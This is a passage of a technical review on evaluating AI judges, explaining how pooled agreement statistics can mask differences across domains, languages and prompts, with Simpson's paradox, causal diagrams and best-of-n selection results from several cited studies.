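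Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three whenever a rubric has more than a handful of criteria. They also warn that as slices get smaller, criteria on which the human labels never vary become more common. Correlations are undefined in such a slice, and they advise researchers to list it with its counts and mark the coefficient as not available, because dropping it without saying so would change the macro-average. A judge that misreads an answer may get several criteria wrong at once, so they also advise resampling whole answers when estimating uncertainty. Treating every verdict as independent makes the margin of error look too small.

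A macro-average across domains gives a domain with 50 items as much weight as one with 5,000. Equal weighting suits someone who wants a judge with no weak spots, but the average doesn't estimate how the judge will perform on a company's actual traffic.

### Judges that change places

The evidence so far concerns how high a judge's agreement is. Someone choosing a judge might accept an inflated figure as long as the best judge on the pooled data was also the best in each domain. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides a way to check this. The study ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. The table gives the kappa and rank of six of the judges.

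| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (joint 8th) | 0.309 (18th) | 0.745 (18th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15th) | 0.653 (7th) | 0.873 (joint 6th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

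The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 places lower by kappa on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Someone who chose Llama over MiniMax M2.7 based on its MT-Bench kappa would have gained 0.035 there and lost 0.43 on JudgeBench. Pooling the items would mostly hide this, because only about 6% of them come from JudgeBench. A judge's accuracy could fall by 30 points on JudgeBench and by only about two points overall.

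Accuracy cannot show a reversal when all the judges see the same items, so none of these results is one. The differences between Llama and MiniMax partly cancel across benchmarks, and which of the two comes out ahead overall depends on the sizes of the benchmarks.

Some of the movement in rank is noise, because all 21 judges fall within 0.135 of one another on MT-Bench, and the margin of error on each kappa there is about 0.03 even if the comparisons are independent. Llama placed fifth but could easily have placed tenth. Its poor result on JudgeBench is much harder to attribute to chance, since the median judge scored 0.596 and the margin of error is about 0.1.

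A more serious objection to using this study as evidence about domains is that the benchmarks differ in much more than subject matter. JudgeBench covers mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, and MT-Bench's eight categories include many of the same subjects. But MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench labels record which answer is objectively correct. MT-Bench also allows ties, which Norman and colleagues count in its kappa but not in the exact-match accuracy they compare it with. Part of the 34-to-41-point gap they report between the two measures therefore comes from leaving out the ties, not from correcting for chance.

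The objection seems right. When the 21 judges are ranked by kappa, the JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings correlate at 0.89, but the MT-Bench ranking correlates with each of them at only 0.51. The main difference is therefore between MT-Bench's votes and the other two benchmarks' labels. The study is good evidence against choosing a judge on one benchmark, but it cannot show how much domain alone matters, which would take comparisons where fewer other things vary.

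### Rankings by type of prompt

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) offers one such comparison, because its users vote in the same way whatever they ask about. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics and grouped these into 53 categories. They then ranked the models in each category by win rate, excluding ties, and compared each ranking with the overall one.

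The rankings in some categories were nearly the same as the overall ranking, while others were quite different. The rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web front ends, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

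These are human votes about models, with no AI judge involved, but they matter for checking judges. Suppose a judge ranked the models in the voters' overall order in every category. It would look perfect when validated on the pooled votes, but its correlation with the voters on data processing would be 0.60, and its ranking would steer a company that needed a model for that work away from three of the best ones.

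Chance explains some of the differences here too. A typical category has about 2,600 votes, which gives each model roughly 100 comparisons before ties are removed, and picking out the lowest of 53 correlations exaggerates the spread. But chance is unlikely to explain MiniMax-M1's result in mathematics, which was more than eight standard errors from the model's win rate elsewhere. Even across all 2,809 combinations of model and category, chance would rarely produce a deviation much above four standard errors.

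The pooled ranking also reflects an odd mix of prompts. Programming and AI account for about 30% of them. More than 1,000 consist only of a greeting, and users still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Another 205 ask how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Few companies have traffic like this, so the pooled ranking is relevant to few of them.

The meaning of a vote also changes with the subject. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check 2,143 pairs of answers to mathematical questions with a definite solution, keeping only pairs where both models agreed on which answers were right. In 23% of the pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. An AI judge that made no mistakes in mathematics would contradict about a quarter of those votes. A judge could therefore have low agreement with voters on mathematics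 because it is more accurate than they are, and a pooled figure would count those disagreements against it.

Reporting each domain's accuracy separately lets readers choose how to weight the domains. Jung and colleagues built an interface that updates the ranking as users select and weight the categories that matter to them. Readers can compute the pooled accuracy for any mix of domains, including the original one, if they have each domain's accuracy and number of items, but they can't recover those figures from the pooled accuracy alone.

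### A harm that two contexts concealed

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, the study of bias spillover, holds even more constant. Its questions come from one benchmark, BBQ, which tests for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions about people. Half of the questions are ambiguous: the text doesn't contain enough information, and the right answer is always some version of "unknown". The other half add a detail that identifies the right person. The researchers trained three small models to be less biased about gender, then measured how their accuracy changed on questions about other attributes. On physical appearance, the changes in percentage points were:

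| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

For physical appearance, the two contexts moved in opposite directions in all three models, so pooling them canceled the effects rather than just diluting them.

The cancellation depends on BBQ's design, which has equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. For Llama, the pooled gain would become a loss if ambiguous questions made up more than about 59% of the benchmark. In ordinary use, people may well ask models about strangers without giving enough information to justify an answer, in which case the loss on ambiguous questions would matter more.

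The evidence is strong for physical appearance, where the decline on ambiguous questions was significant in every model. It is weaker for sexual orientation and disability status, the other two attributes the paper highlights, where accuracy fell significantly only in Llama, by 5.6 and 4.0 points. With so many combinations of model and attribute, a few such results could be chance. This example uses BBQ's answer key instead of an AI judge, but a judge's errors could cancel in the same way. There is also less reason than usual to suspect that analysts searched for a split that gave a striking result, because BBQ's creators had already built the two contexts into the benchmark.

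### Evidence by language

Language is the easiest domain boundary to control because researchers can translate an item without changing its content. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) used five sets of parallel texts covering 25 languages. Five judges assessed the same answers in each language. The researchers treated each language as a separate rater and computed Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They reported an average of about 0.3, but the values they list average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

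Those numbers make the problem look worse than it is. To keep the texts parallel, Fu and Liu had the judges assess only reference answers, all of which were correct. A good judge says "correct" nearly every time, and kappa is then low for the same reason as in the eye examinations. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers to reading questions and had a kappa of 0.14, which together imply that its verdicts in two languages differed for only about 4% of answers. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted only 66% of them. Those figures imply that its verdicts differed about 21% of the time, or about five times as often as GPT-3.5's, though on a different task.

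Some of the inconsistency is large. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 64% of the correct solutions to mathematical problems, with a kappa of 0.10, so its verdicts on the same solution in two languages differed about 41% of the time. Some of that may not be due to language, since judges sometimes change their verdicts when they grade the same text twice. But Fu and Liu also found that verdicts in German and Spanish tended to match the English ones more closely than verdicts in languages with little training data, such as Telugu, a pattern that random inconsistency alone would not produce.

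An AI judge can be consistent across languages without agreeing with people, and researchers seldom measure that agreement in the languages where it is most in doubt. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use AI judges in such settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with people or an answer key in at least one language, eight made no such comparison, and two checked only whether the judge was consistent. Even a paper that makes the comparison can leave most of its languages unchecked. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

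The few direct comparisons in the review suggest this is risky. In one, people and AI judges agreed less on direct scoring, particularly in Bengali and Odia. In another, covering nine languages, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the human raters disagreed, most of all in languages with fewer resources and in non-Latin scripts. Such a bias would make a chatbot look better in the languages where its developers have the fewest people to check it.

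Some evidence weighs against separate reporting. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three small AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived. On 300 of these round trips, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average of three professional annotators, and agreement was no weaker for the languages with the fewest resources. But the judges only had to compare the original English with the English back-translation. The result suggests that judges have difficulty reading some languages, and that a task that doesn't require reading them avoids the problem. The correlations may also overstate agreement for the harder languages, because translations into them vary more in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

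Han and Kim found that Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked models almost equally well in English and in other languages. This doesn't contradict the findings on Bengali or Telugu either, because "other languages" is itself a pool. If most of its votes are in Spanish, Chinese and other languages with plenty of training data, a failure in Telugu would barely affect the pooled result.

### Domains are pools too

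A figure for a single domain can also hide differences within it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on unaltered concepts and 0.24 on concepts the researchers had deliberately altered. Some of that drop may come from a different balance of labels in the two sets, which affects kappa. Even so, a single figure for medicine would have hidden a weakness in catching errors, and a hospital would presumably want the judge to catch them.

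Topic is therefore only one way to divide the items, and often not the most informative. The sharpest contrasts in this evidence are between preference and correctness, complete and incomplete information, and intact and altered text. Items can also be divided by something other than their content. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), for example, groups them by how much the human raters agreed.

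Researchers can't report every possible slice, so they need a way to decide which differences to report separately. Medical statisticians have faced the same problem when agreement between doctors varies across hospitals or between mild and severe cases. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes tests of whether agreement is equal across such groups, including several for kappa, and develops one for AC1, another chance-corrected measure. If the test finds no difference, researchers can estimate one common level of agreement from the separate groups, which is safer than using a pooled kappa. In the opening example, both domains have a kappa of 0, so the test would find no difference and the common estimate would be 0, while the pooled kappa is 0.64.

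## The case for letting the question decide the comparison

A pooled figure and a set of domain figures can both be accurate and still differ, because they are answers to different questions. On a third view, neither should be the default, and an analyst has to decide what the comparison is for before choosing one. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, made this case by using the same table in two examples. In the first, half of 80 patients with a disease receive a treatment, and the table shows how many recovered.

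| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% of 30 | 70% of 10 |
| Women | 20% of 10 | 30% of 30 |
| All patients | 50% of 40 | 40% of 40 |

The treatment looks better overall but worse for each sex. Men recover more often than women with or without it, and they make up three quarters of the treated group, perhaps because the doctor distrusted the treatment and hesitated to give it to women. Lindley and Novick would therefore not treat a new patient, even one whose sex is unknown.

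The second story uses the same numbers, but the treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. White plants yield more overall but less at each height. A farmer should still sow the white variety, because the variety affects how tall a plant grows, and nobody can pick out the tall plants before sowing.

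Since the same numbers support opposite decisions, no purely numerical rule can settle which rows to use. Lindley and Novick asked which earlier cases a new case resembles, and avoided the word "cause" because they thought nobody had defined it well enough. A new patient resembles earlier patients of the same sex, and a new seed resembles earlier seeds of the same variety. The same question applies to an AI judge, because people rate a sample of answers to learn about the ones they will never rate.

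Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, returns to causes as the basis for choosing a table. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and uses it to decide between the pooled table and the separate ones. This also explains why Simpson preferred the separate answers for his patients, since sex affected both treatment and survival in the trial. He preferred the pooled answer for his playing cards, where the baby had handled some kinds of card more than others, so a card's colour and type both affected how dirty it was.

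### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder affects both variables whose relationship the analyst wants to measure. In the coding-and-writing example, domain affects both the length of an answer and the judge's error, so the analyst should compare long and short answers within each domain. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that choose a model for each request. If the system sends harder requests to a larger model, the system's logs can make that model look worse.

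Domain is seldom the only confounder. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, compares how the same judge ranks answers to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences between questions as the cause, but a longer answer may also contain more sound medical information, which a judge should reward.

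Subtracting the human score from the AI score helps to separate the two. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows this with simulated ratings of requests written by language learners. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the AI scores. The gap between AI and human scores grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. This revealed a bias that the researchers had planted and that their earlier checks of reliability and agreement had missed.

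A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect, as height does in the plant story. In the invented data on coding and writing, the judge looked 0.13 more lenient toward long answers in the pool but was 0.05 harsher on them in each domain. Suppose the two rows, with the same numbers, instead stand for answers with headings and bullet points and answers in plain prose. Suppose also that models add formatting because an answer is long, and that nothing else links length and formatting. A developer who wants to know how the judge will respond if a model starts writing longer answers should now use the pooled +0.13, since the extra length will bring extra formatting. The −0.05 is the effect of length with formatting held fixed, which would matter to a developer who strips out the formatting before the judge sees the answers.

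Some questions call for holding a mediator fixed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ask which model a judge would prefer if both wrote answers of the same length. A model's identity affects the length of its answers, so length is a mediator, and they remove its influence on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends splitting the Berkeley admissions data by department on similar grounds. An applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, but someone looking for discrimination inside departments wants only the direct effect of sex on admission.

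Direct effects need extra care, though. Lindley and Novick, following Frederic Lord, point out that the plant data give no information about white plants that someone has forced to grow tall. Similarly, answers that happen to be long and plain may differ from long answers whose formatting a developer has removed.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Selecting cases by a collider can create an association between its causes. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once someone reveals that at least one coin landed tails, the results are no longer independent.

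The same thing can happen in a validation sample. Suppose the judge over-scores half of the long answers and half of the short ones by 0.1, and scores the rest correctly. Users complain about every long answer and every over-scored one. If the company asks people to rate only the answers that drew complaints, the sample will contain all the long answers, with a mean error of 0.05, but only the over-scored short ones, with a mean error of 0.10. The judge will appear 0.05 harsher on long answers, although length has no effect on its errors. Drawing the sample at random from all answers would avoid the problem.

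Pearl's back-door criterion covers all three cases. To estimate how length affects the judge's error, the analyst should compare answers within slices of a variable that meets two conditions. Length must not affect the variable, directly or indirectly, and the variable must block every path between length and error that starts with an arrow into length. Domain meets both conditions in the original example. Formatting and complaints fail the first because length affects them. If no path between length and error starts with an arrow into length, the pooled comparison gives the total effect.

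### Weighting the slices

Once the analyst has chosen the slices, standardisation combines them using the same weights for both groups:

standardised gap = Σ w × (mean error on long answers − mean error on short answers)

The sum runs over the slices, and w is each slice's share of a mix that the analyst chooses. Lindley and Novick weight their patients as half men and half women. With that mix, 40% of treated patients would recover, compared with 50% of untreated patients, so the treatment loses its apparent advantage.

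In the coding-and-writing example, equal weights give 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Any other weights would give the same result, because the gap is the same in both domains. If the gap were −0.05 in coding and +0.03 in writing, equal weights would give −0.01, while a mix with one-fifth coding would give +0.014. Each figure would be correct for its own mix. According to the encyclopedia, an average effect can genuinely differ between populations, so a standardised figure is incomplete without its weights.

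The judge's mean error depends on the mix of coding and writing answers, even when the effect of length does not. If the share of long answers stays at 80% in coding and 20% in writing, the mean errors remain +0.16 and −0.11. Raising coding's share of all answers from half to nine-tenths then raises the overall mean error from 0.025 to 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × (−0.11) = 0.133, which is more than five times as large, although the judge has not changed. With about 41% coding, the overall mean error would be zero.

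The pooled gap between long and short answers also falls, from +0.13 to about +0.03, although the gap inside each domain stays at −0.05. Someone who monitored only the pooled gap might conclude that the judge had nearly stopped favoring long answers, even though it never favored them within any domain.

Standardisation requires every slice that receives weight to contain both long and short answers. Similarly, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* says that length adjustment requires some long and some short answers from each model.

 

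The paper, published in 2024, describes a case where training made a model's answers 1,883 characters longer on average, which may have left too few short answers for a reliable adjustment. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains clinical language models, compared each new model with its base model on 516 questions. For four of the new models, the two models' answers were similar in length on only 6 to 50 questions.

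### Three questions about a judge

Developers often want to know one of three things about a judge, and each calls for a different quantity.

| Question | Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How far off will the judge's scores be on average in this application? | Mean error, weighted by the application's own mix | +0.025 with half coding, +0.133 with nine-tenths |
| Does a longer answer change the judge's error? | Standardised gap between long and short answers | −0.05 |
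| Can the judge pick the best of several answers to one prompt? | Within-prompt agreement: how well it orders answers to the same prompt as people do | Unknown without several answers to each prompt |

Estimating the average error is a descriptive task, so it requires the right mix of cases but no causal diagram. Some critics of Pearl stress that not every reversal involves causes. The encyclopedia gives an example from Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in which big marbles are more often red than small ones in each of two bags, but less often red when the bags are combined. Anyone trying to predict the color of a marble drawn from the combined bags should use the combined proportions. A company estimating next month's average error is in the same position, provided it knows next month's mix of cases.

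Tracking that average over time can mislead a company about whether its judge is improving. The encyclopedia describes baseball batters who strike out more often because pitchers now throw more difficult pitches, even though the batters have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones. Likewise, if hard prompts become more common, a judge can improve on both easy and hard prompts while its overall accuracy falls.

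Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem gives the condition that rules this out. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes. New instructions that make a judge more accurate in every domain will therefore make it more accurate overall, unless they also change the mix of answers it judges. That could happen if developers train a model on the judge's scores and the model starts writing different kinds of answers.

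Even a figure for a single domain can be too broad to show how well an AI judge chooses among answers to one prompt, because it may mix differences between prompts with differences between answers. A good ranking of models doesn't show this either. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another almost perfectly on the ranking of models (average correlation 0.989), but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.69 to 0.77.

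### The diagram is an assumption

Pearl considers the paradox "resolved", but resolving it requires the right diagram. The diagrams for the patients and the plants can generate identical data, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Knowing which variable came first is not always enough either. Pearl gives two diagrams in which the third variable may come before or after the treatment. In one, the analyst should split by that variable. In the other, splitting would create a false association, because one unseen cause affects both the third variable and the treatment, and another affects both the third variable and the outcome.

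An experiment can replace part of the diagram. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic change in a judge's score after an edit that leaves an answer's facts and logic intact. Shin and Sala also use controlled changes to measure what judges respond to. If researchers lengthen answers in every domain and compare each one with its original, domain can't explain the difference in scores. They still have to assume that the edit changed only length, and padding an answer may also make it less clear.

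This kind of test measures how length affects the judge's score. If people also respond to length, that differs from how length affects the judge's error. Dubois and colleagues say that the designers of AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, originally did not control for length because human raters had shown similar biases. To find out whether a judge favours length more than people do, researchers need human ratings of both versions. Similarly, Frauen and colleagues point out that if a judge is biased towards long answers, then however many answers it scores, researchers cannot learn how a design change affects users without unbiased human labels.

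### Redrawn slices and repeated reversals

An analyst who dislikes a result can look for a split that changes it, then draw a diagram to justify the split. Writing down the question, the diagram and the slices before seeing the results makes this harder. It also helps to test how fragile a reversal is. Yang and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the outcome labels behind each reversal they found and repeated this 10,000 times. Reversals based on larger groups of records were more likely to survive.

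The members of a slice can also change while its definition stays the same. The encyclopedia gives the example of American school-leavers taking the SAT, a college admission test. Their average verbal score rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, although it fell within every group of students with the same school grade. Schools had begun grading more generously, so the best students in each grade group moved up to the next.

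The same could happen if a company compares two versions of a judge at each level of stated confidence. Suppose the old version marks 20% of its verdicts as highly confident, and is right on about 95% of those and about 75% of the rest. The new version marks 60% as highly confident, and is right on about 90% of those and about 70% of the rest. Accuracy has fallen by five points at each level of confidence, but overall accuracy has risen from 79% to 82%. The overall figures show which version makes fewer mistakes, though someone who plans to accept only the confident verdicts needs the separate figures.

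Even an honest choice of slices may leave out a confounder. In the coding-and-writing example, suppose that in each domain three quarters of the short answers are in English, three quarters of the long ones are in other languages, and the judge is 0.14 more lenient on English. The share of answers in English is then 50 percentage points lower among long answers, so language contributes −0.5 × 0.14 = −0.07 to the gap between long and short answers. Since the gap in each domain is −0.05, the gap among answers in the same domain and language must be +0.02. The judge therefore appears 0.13 more lenient on long answers in the pool, 0.05 harsher within domains, and 0.02 more lenient within domain and language. If the language of the prompt affects the length of the answer, and no other confounder remains, the last figure is the effect of length.

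Dai and Wang give an example with three such reversals. One option succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. Splitting the cases by one factor makes the first option worse in both slices, 20% against 35% and 89% against 94%. Splitting again by a second factor makes it better in all four slices, and adding a third makes it worse in all eight. But the smallest of the eight slices holds only about 0.2% of the first option's cases. An ordinary validation set could not establish a pattern that depends on slices this small.

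Splitting the data further does not always bring the analyst closer to the truth. Pearl describes a system of five extra variables in which the association can reverse each time the analyst adjusts for one more. Adjusting for the first variable gives the correct effect. Adding the second, a collider, introduces bias, and adding the third removes it.

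## Agreement between prompts and agreement within a prompt

Developers often use best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers to one prompt and an AI judge picks the one to show. This depends only on within-prompt agreement, which is how closely the judge's ranking of answers to the same prompt matches human raters' ranking. If the judge and the raters both score answers to arithmetic questions higher than answers to legal ones, that is between-prompt agreement, which doesn't help the judge choose among four answers to the same legal question. A correlation computed over all the answers mixes the two kinds of agreement, so whether it misleads depends on which kind matters for the decision.

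### Splitting the covariance

Suppose the judge and the human reference each score every answer, and every prompt has the same number of answers. Each score is that rater's average for the prompt plus the answer's deviation from that average. If a judge gives four answers to a prompt 80, 70, 70 and 60, the prompt average is 70 and the deviations are +10, 0, 0 and −10.

The covariance of the two sets of scores is the average product of their distances from their overall means. Each distance now has two parts, so multiplying them out gives four products. Two of these multiply a prompt average by a deviation, and they sum to zero because the deviations within each prompt cancel. This leaves:

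covariance of scores = covariance of prompt averages + covariance of deviations

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the pooled correlation:

r = √(B_J × B_H) × r_between + √(W_J × W_H) × r_within

Here B_J is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between prompts, and W_J = 1 − B_J is the share within prompts. B_H and W_H are the same shares for the human reference. r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. The two square roots add up to at most 1, so when both correlations are positive, the pooled correlation cannot exceed the larger one.

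If most of the variance lies between prompts, r_within hardly affects the pooled correlation. A judge that gives every answer the exact human average for its prompt can only choose at random among answers to the same prompt, because it ties them all. Its pooled correlation is still √B_H, or 0.90 if 81% of the human variance lies between prompts. Pooling inflates the correlation here, with each prompt as a slice, in the same way that it inflated kappa for the judge that used only an answer's domain.

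Pairwise verdicts are mostly free of this problem because the judge compares two answers to the same prompt. If the order of the answers is random, the first one wins about half the time on every prompt, which leaves little variation between prompts to inflate the pooled figure. Agreement between prompts therefore contributes little to the 85% agreement on MT-Bench.

### Best-of-four selection on 5,000 prompts

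In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four serious answers: two from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

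Over all the answers, the correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Within prompts it was 0.27. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts, so the formula becomes:

0.47 = 0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27

The between-prompt correlation of 0.53 is not in the paper but follows from the other figures. The between-prompt term contributes 0.41 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. With the same shares of variance, a judge that could not order answers to the same prompt at all would still have reached 0.41, and one that ordered them perfectly could have reached only about 0.63.

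To measure how useful the judge was, Landesberg calculated its recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over prompts. Random choice has a recovery of 0% and perfect choice has a recovery of 100%. The judge's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

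Recovery can be a severe measure. In one of Landesberg's illustrations, four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that always chose the second-best answer would get 0.70, so its recovery would be −27%.

A recovery of about 21% is roughly what a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 should produce. Suppose that within each prompt the judge's scores and the true qualities are standardised and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. An answer with judge score s has an expected quality of ρ × s. Picking the answer with the highest judge score therefore yields, on average, ρ times the expected maximum, while perfect selection yields the expected maximum. Recovery is the ratio of the two, so it equals ρ for any number of answers. Real scores have ties and are not normal, which may explain why recovery is 21% rather than 27%.

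### Five more judges

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

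The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt one for every judge. Recovery stayed within about six points of the within-prompt correlation in all five cases, so the simple formula works well here. It works better than the paper's table of thresholds. According to the table, a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, but the main judge had 0.27 and did not reach 25%.

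A pooled correlation may still be useful for choosing a judge. It ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, whereas the within-prompt correlation ranks GPT-4.1-mini above Claude Sonnet 4, which recovered more. But the pooled correlation is a poor guide to how much a judge will help. Someone who read 0.47 as "about half as good as perfect selection" would expect twice the benefit that Gemini 2.5 Flash delivered.

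### Ties and pairwise judging

The main judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs. The reference scores were tied in 16.1% of pairs. In 99% of 500 sampled prompts, at least two answers shared the judge's top score, which left the final choice to chance. When the judge and the reference both separated two answers, they agreed on the better one 67.6% of the time. Counting the judge's ties as half right lowers that to 55.2%.

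Some evidence in the paper counts against Landesberg's view that coarse scores are a major bottleneck. In a simulation, going from a continuous scale to one with 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Averaging five scores for each answer cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Four of the five judges in the table tied on 55% to 61% of pairs, yet their recovery ranged from 19% to 48%. A scale with 20 levels is probably fine enough for a judge that spreads its scores over all of them, and a finer scale will not necessarily help a judge that gives nearly every competent answer one of a few high scores.

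Asking the judge to compare two answers directly should force it to look for a difference. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, allowing the judge to declare a tie only if it could not distinguish the answers:

| Method | Tied pairs | Agreement on untied pairs | Agreement with ties half right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Compare the two answers | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

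In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference scores were not. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Five hundred of the 7,000 pairs contained a serious answer and a deliberately bad one, which made the task easier for both methods.

The gain did not carry over reliably to four answers. Comparing every pair then takes six calls to the judge, while scoring each answer separately takes four. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with all six comparisons, which used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that developers pay for). On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. One possible reason is that counting wins ignores the size of each difference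 and can leave answers tied.

A larger test, on 3,741 prompts, had the opposite result. Using the available comparisons raised best-of-four recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. There is too little evidence to recommend either method for four answers, so a developer would have to test both on the kind of answers the judge will evaluate.

### Where the reference scores came from

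The reference scores attached to the Chatbot Arena prompts probably came from another model rather than from human votes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Arena prompts (4,961 kept) and answers from the same five sources, including the deliberately bad one. Its reference scores came from GPT-5, and its judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. If Landesberg reused those scores, the experiment measured how well a judge agrees with a stronger model, not with human raters.

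This also casts doubt on whether the judge was GPT-5. If GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, then a GPT-5 judge was compared with itself, and a correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low when its successor GPT-5.2 reached 0.87. Landesberg reports running the judge at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, but Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-5 did not offer that setting, though they did run GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0. In a separate test against GPT-5.2's scores, GPT-4.1-nano had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, close to the main judge's 0.47 and 0.27. GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% on 40 prompts is also hard to reconcile with 21.0% on 5,000.

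The simplest explanation is that the main judge's scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, though neither paper confirms it. If they did, the gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation would still hold, since it appeared with every other judge. The pairwise result would be much weaker. If GPT-4.1-nano gave the separate scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, the rise from 21.1% to 61.2% would partly reflect the switch to a better judge, whose comparisons were also checked against its own earlier scores.

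Another of Landesberg's tests avoids the problem because its labels record whether an answer is right. It used 512 math problems with 32 answers each. Only 30% of the variance in the labels was between problems, compared with 81% in the main data, so pooling could inflate the correlation less. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The gap between the correlations was smaller, as the formula predicts, but the judge was still not very good at picking a correct answer.

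### How the choice of candidates changes the result

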